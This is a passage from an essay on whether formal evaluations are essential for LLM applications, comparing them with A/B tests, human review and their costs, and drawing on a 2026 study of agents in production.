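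Some practitioners, such as Reganti and Badam, take a position between the two camps. In *Eval Theatre*, Steve (2026) finds them noticeably less enthusiastic about evals than Husain and Shankar, but their method still compares a system's logged behaviour with behaviour the team wrote down in advance. Like the enthusiasts, they want teams to study what their systems do, and they disagree mainly about how much a fixed set of tests can achieve.

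### Can an A/B test replace an eval?

Another objection is that evals measure a proxy for what matters, whereas A/B tests measure the effects on users. Spotify's experiments are good evidence for this because they revealed harm that no eval had flagged. For a music service, it may be reasonable to give a few people a worse version for two weeks to get a reliable answer.

A/B testing a symptom checker puts users at much greater risk. Suppose the current version gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, and a new version doubles that to two in 1,000. An A/B test would need about 23,500 users per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. During the test, the new version would give dangerous advice to about 47 people, roughly 23 more than the old version would in a group of the same size.

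Drug companies can't be sure how a drug affects people until they test it on people, but they first use laboratory tests to screen out the most dangerous candidates. In the same way, evals can catch dangerous failures in an LLM application, even if they otherwise predict users' experience badly. If the team writes 500 cases that resemble emergencies, it can find many kinds of dangerous advice before any patient reads it.

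A/B tests are also impractical for many products. A company with 20 business customers, each with its own version of a system, may never have enough similar users to compare.

### How companies test deployed agents

The best evidence that companies manage without formal evals comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilots. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents and analysed the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

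Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. This is close to what practitioners call an evaluation set. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five teams, one built its set from scratch with experts' answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

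The survey asked how respondents evaluated their agents and allowed several answers.

| Method | Share of deployed systems |
|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74 percent |
| LLM judge | 52 percent |
| Fixed rules | 42 percent |

Only 31 people answered this question, so 74 percent is 23 systems. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the 95 percent interval would run from 57 to 86 percent. Many teams combined methods, and 39 percent used both people and LLM judges. In the interviews, every team with an LLM judge also used human review. Typically the judge rated its confidence in each output, experts reviewed the low-confidence outputs, and the team checked a random sample of the rest.

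Teams also kept their agents reliable by limiting what the agents could do. In the survey, 68 percent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 agents in the interviews followed a workflow their developers had set in advance. One, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. Another investigates technical incidents but can only write reports for engineers, not change the running system. Just over half of the surveyed agents served a company's own employees, for whom errors usually do less harm and help is close by.

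This is a reasonable way to make a deployment less consequential, and it supports the sceptics' point that a company can reduce a risk without measuring it. But it makes the agent less useful, and it mainly controls actions. As far as the decision describes it, Air Canada's chatbot only answered questions, and Moffatt lost money because of what it wrote.

The 75 percent figure is also weaker support for skipping evals than it first appears. Many of these teams lacked good tests because the tests were hard to build. In seven of the 20 cases, incomplete tests forced teams to rely on expert review while they built their own test sets from scratch. Two teams needed months to collect and label data. A company that builds voice agents has to adapt the tools and dialogue to each client, which makes tests harder to build. The insurance team gets some of its feedback only when a patient's approval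 is late or someone loses money.

The results also can't show how well the untested systems work. Pan and colleagues studied agents still in use, not any that had failed and disappeared, and they didn't measure how often the agents harmed anyone. Reliability was a common worry. Of the 29 people who answered a question about their challenges, 38 percent ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as the biggest.

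Pan and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the sample. They found the first teams through professional contacts before broadening the search. They advertised the survey at events and a course connected with Berkeley, among other places, so it probably reached many people in their networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies don't allow staff to take part in such studies. The systems used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

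### Does human review replace evals?

The 74 percent figure covers two different activities. In one, an expert grades the agent's outputs during development to find out how good they are. This is an eval with a human grader, and a company that does it systematically already does what the argument for evals requires. LangWatch considers this a petty point because it sees the real dispute as whether to write evals down. Writing them down is useful because a team that keeps the expert's cases and verdicts can run the same cases on the next version and compare the results.

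Some deployments have a person approve each output before it takes effect. This safeguard is part of the system, and it can prevent harm, but it doesn't tell the company how often the assistant is wrong unless someone counts the rejections. The safeguard can also fail. Suppose a retailer's assistant proposes the wrong decision on 5 percent of claims and a clerk catches 80 percent of those errors, so 1 percent of claims are decided wrongly. If the clerk gets tired or learns to trust the assistant, and catches only 30 percent, the share rises to 3.5 percent. A test of the assistant alone would not detect the change, because the assistant is the same as before. The retailer could detect it by adding some claims with known errors to the clerk's queue, which would be an eval of the clerk and the assistant together.

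Pan and colleagues also count checks by end users as human review. This makes sense when the user is an engineer who reads a proposed repair before applying it, but user checks don't protect someone like Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the answer.

At two minutes each, reviewing all 274 of the retailer's daily conversations would also take about nine hours of staff time. The retailer would eventually want to review only some of them, but it would need to know how the assistant performs on the others before it could safely stop reviewing those.

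### What evals cost

Estimates of how much work evals take vary widely. Husain puts it at 60 to 80 percent of development time, while Lenny's Newsletter, introducing an interview with Husain and Shankar, promises a method that takes 30 minutes a week after setup. As a minimum, Husain suggests that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever the team makes a significant change.

These figures measure different things. The large one includes reading traces and understanding failures, much of which a team without evals would still have to do when users complained. Husain compares evaluation to debugging, which few companies would budget for separately. The small figures leave out the initial setup and can't include building and checking several LLM judges.

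Larger eval systems take longer to build but can save time later. The team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, took three months to build one after its agent was already in wide use, according to Anthropic. The video-editing company Descript built one from real users' projects. Descript employees Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) write in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that the system takes under six hours to report on quality, cost and speed after each change of model. They don't give the cost of building it.

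A company can compare the cost of evals with their likely benefit. Suppose the retailer spends $30,000 on evals in the first year, and each wrongly refused claim costs it $45. The evals pay for themselves if they prevent 667 wrong refusals, or about one in every 150 of its 100,000 conversations. With the same costs, a shop that has 2,000 conversations a year would have to prevent a wrong refusal in a third of them, which is implausible. That shop should use Husain's half-hour review and put its payment limits in code.

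Such calculations are the sceptics' strongest argument, because an engineer who spends a month on evals can't spend it on a feature customers have asked for. When a tool's errors cost little and are obvious, the feature may well be worth more. But the $45 covers only the retailer's losses. A customer who can't get a refund for a $64 kettle loses the $64, and the retailer keeps it. The more of the harm falls on other people, the less a company should rely on its own losses to decide how much to test.

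### What kind of evidence supports "essential"?

Much of the evidence that evals are essential is testimony. In July 2025, for example, Willison wrote that a robust approach to evals was the single most important difference between building reliable AI systems and relying on luck. Agreement among experienced people who reached this view independently deserves some weight. But many of the strongest advocates sell courses, software or models, and people who have spent months on evals are unlikely to conclude that the effort was wasted.

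Post-mortems can show that a particular eval would have caught a particular fault, but not how many faults a company would have had without any evals. Surveys such as the one by Pan and colleagues describe what teams do, so they can't show what would have happened if those teams had done something else.

Comparing teams with and without evals would come closer to an answer, but Pan and colleagues didn't do this. Even a large survey could mislead. Teams that build evals may also have more money and more careful engineers, which might make their products better. Or they may build evals because their products are riskier, in which case they could have more incidents even if the evals help.

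Random assignment would solve this problem, but it would take many teams. Suppose 30 percent of teams without evals have a serious incident within a year, and evals cut that to 15 percent. A trial would need about 118 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations have that many comparable teams, and some would rightly refuse to release a medical system untested for an experiment.

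A company with a long release history could run an easier test. It could take 50 past changes that harmed users and 50 that didn't, and run each on an eval set built before any of those changes by someone who didn't know about them. From the share of each group that the evals flag, the company could estimate how many harmful changes they could have prevented and how many harmless ones they would have delayed.
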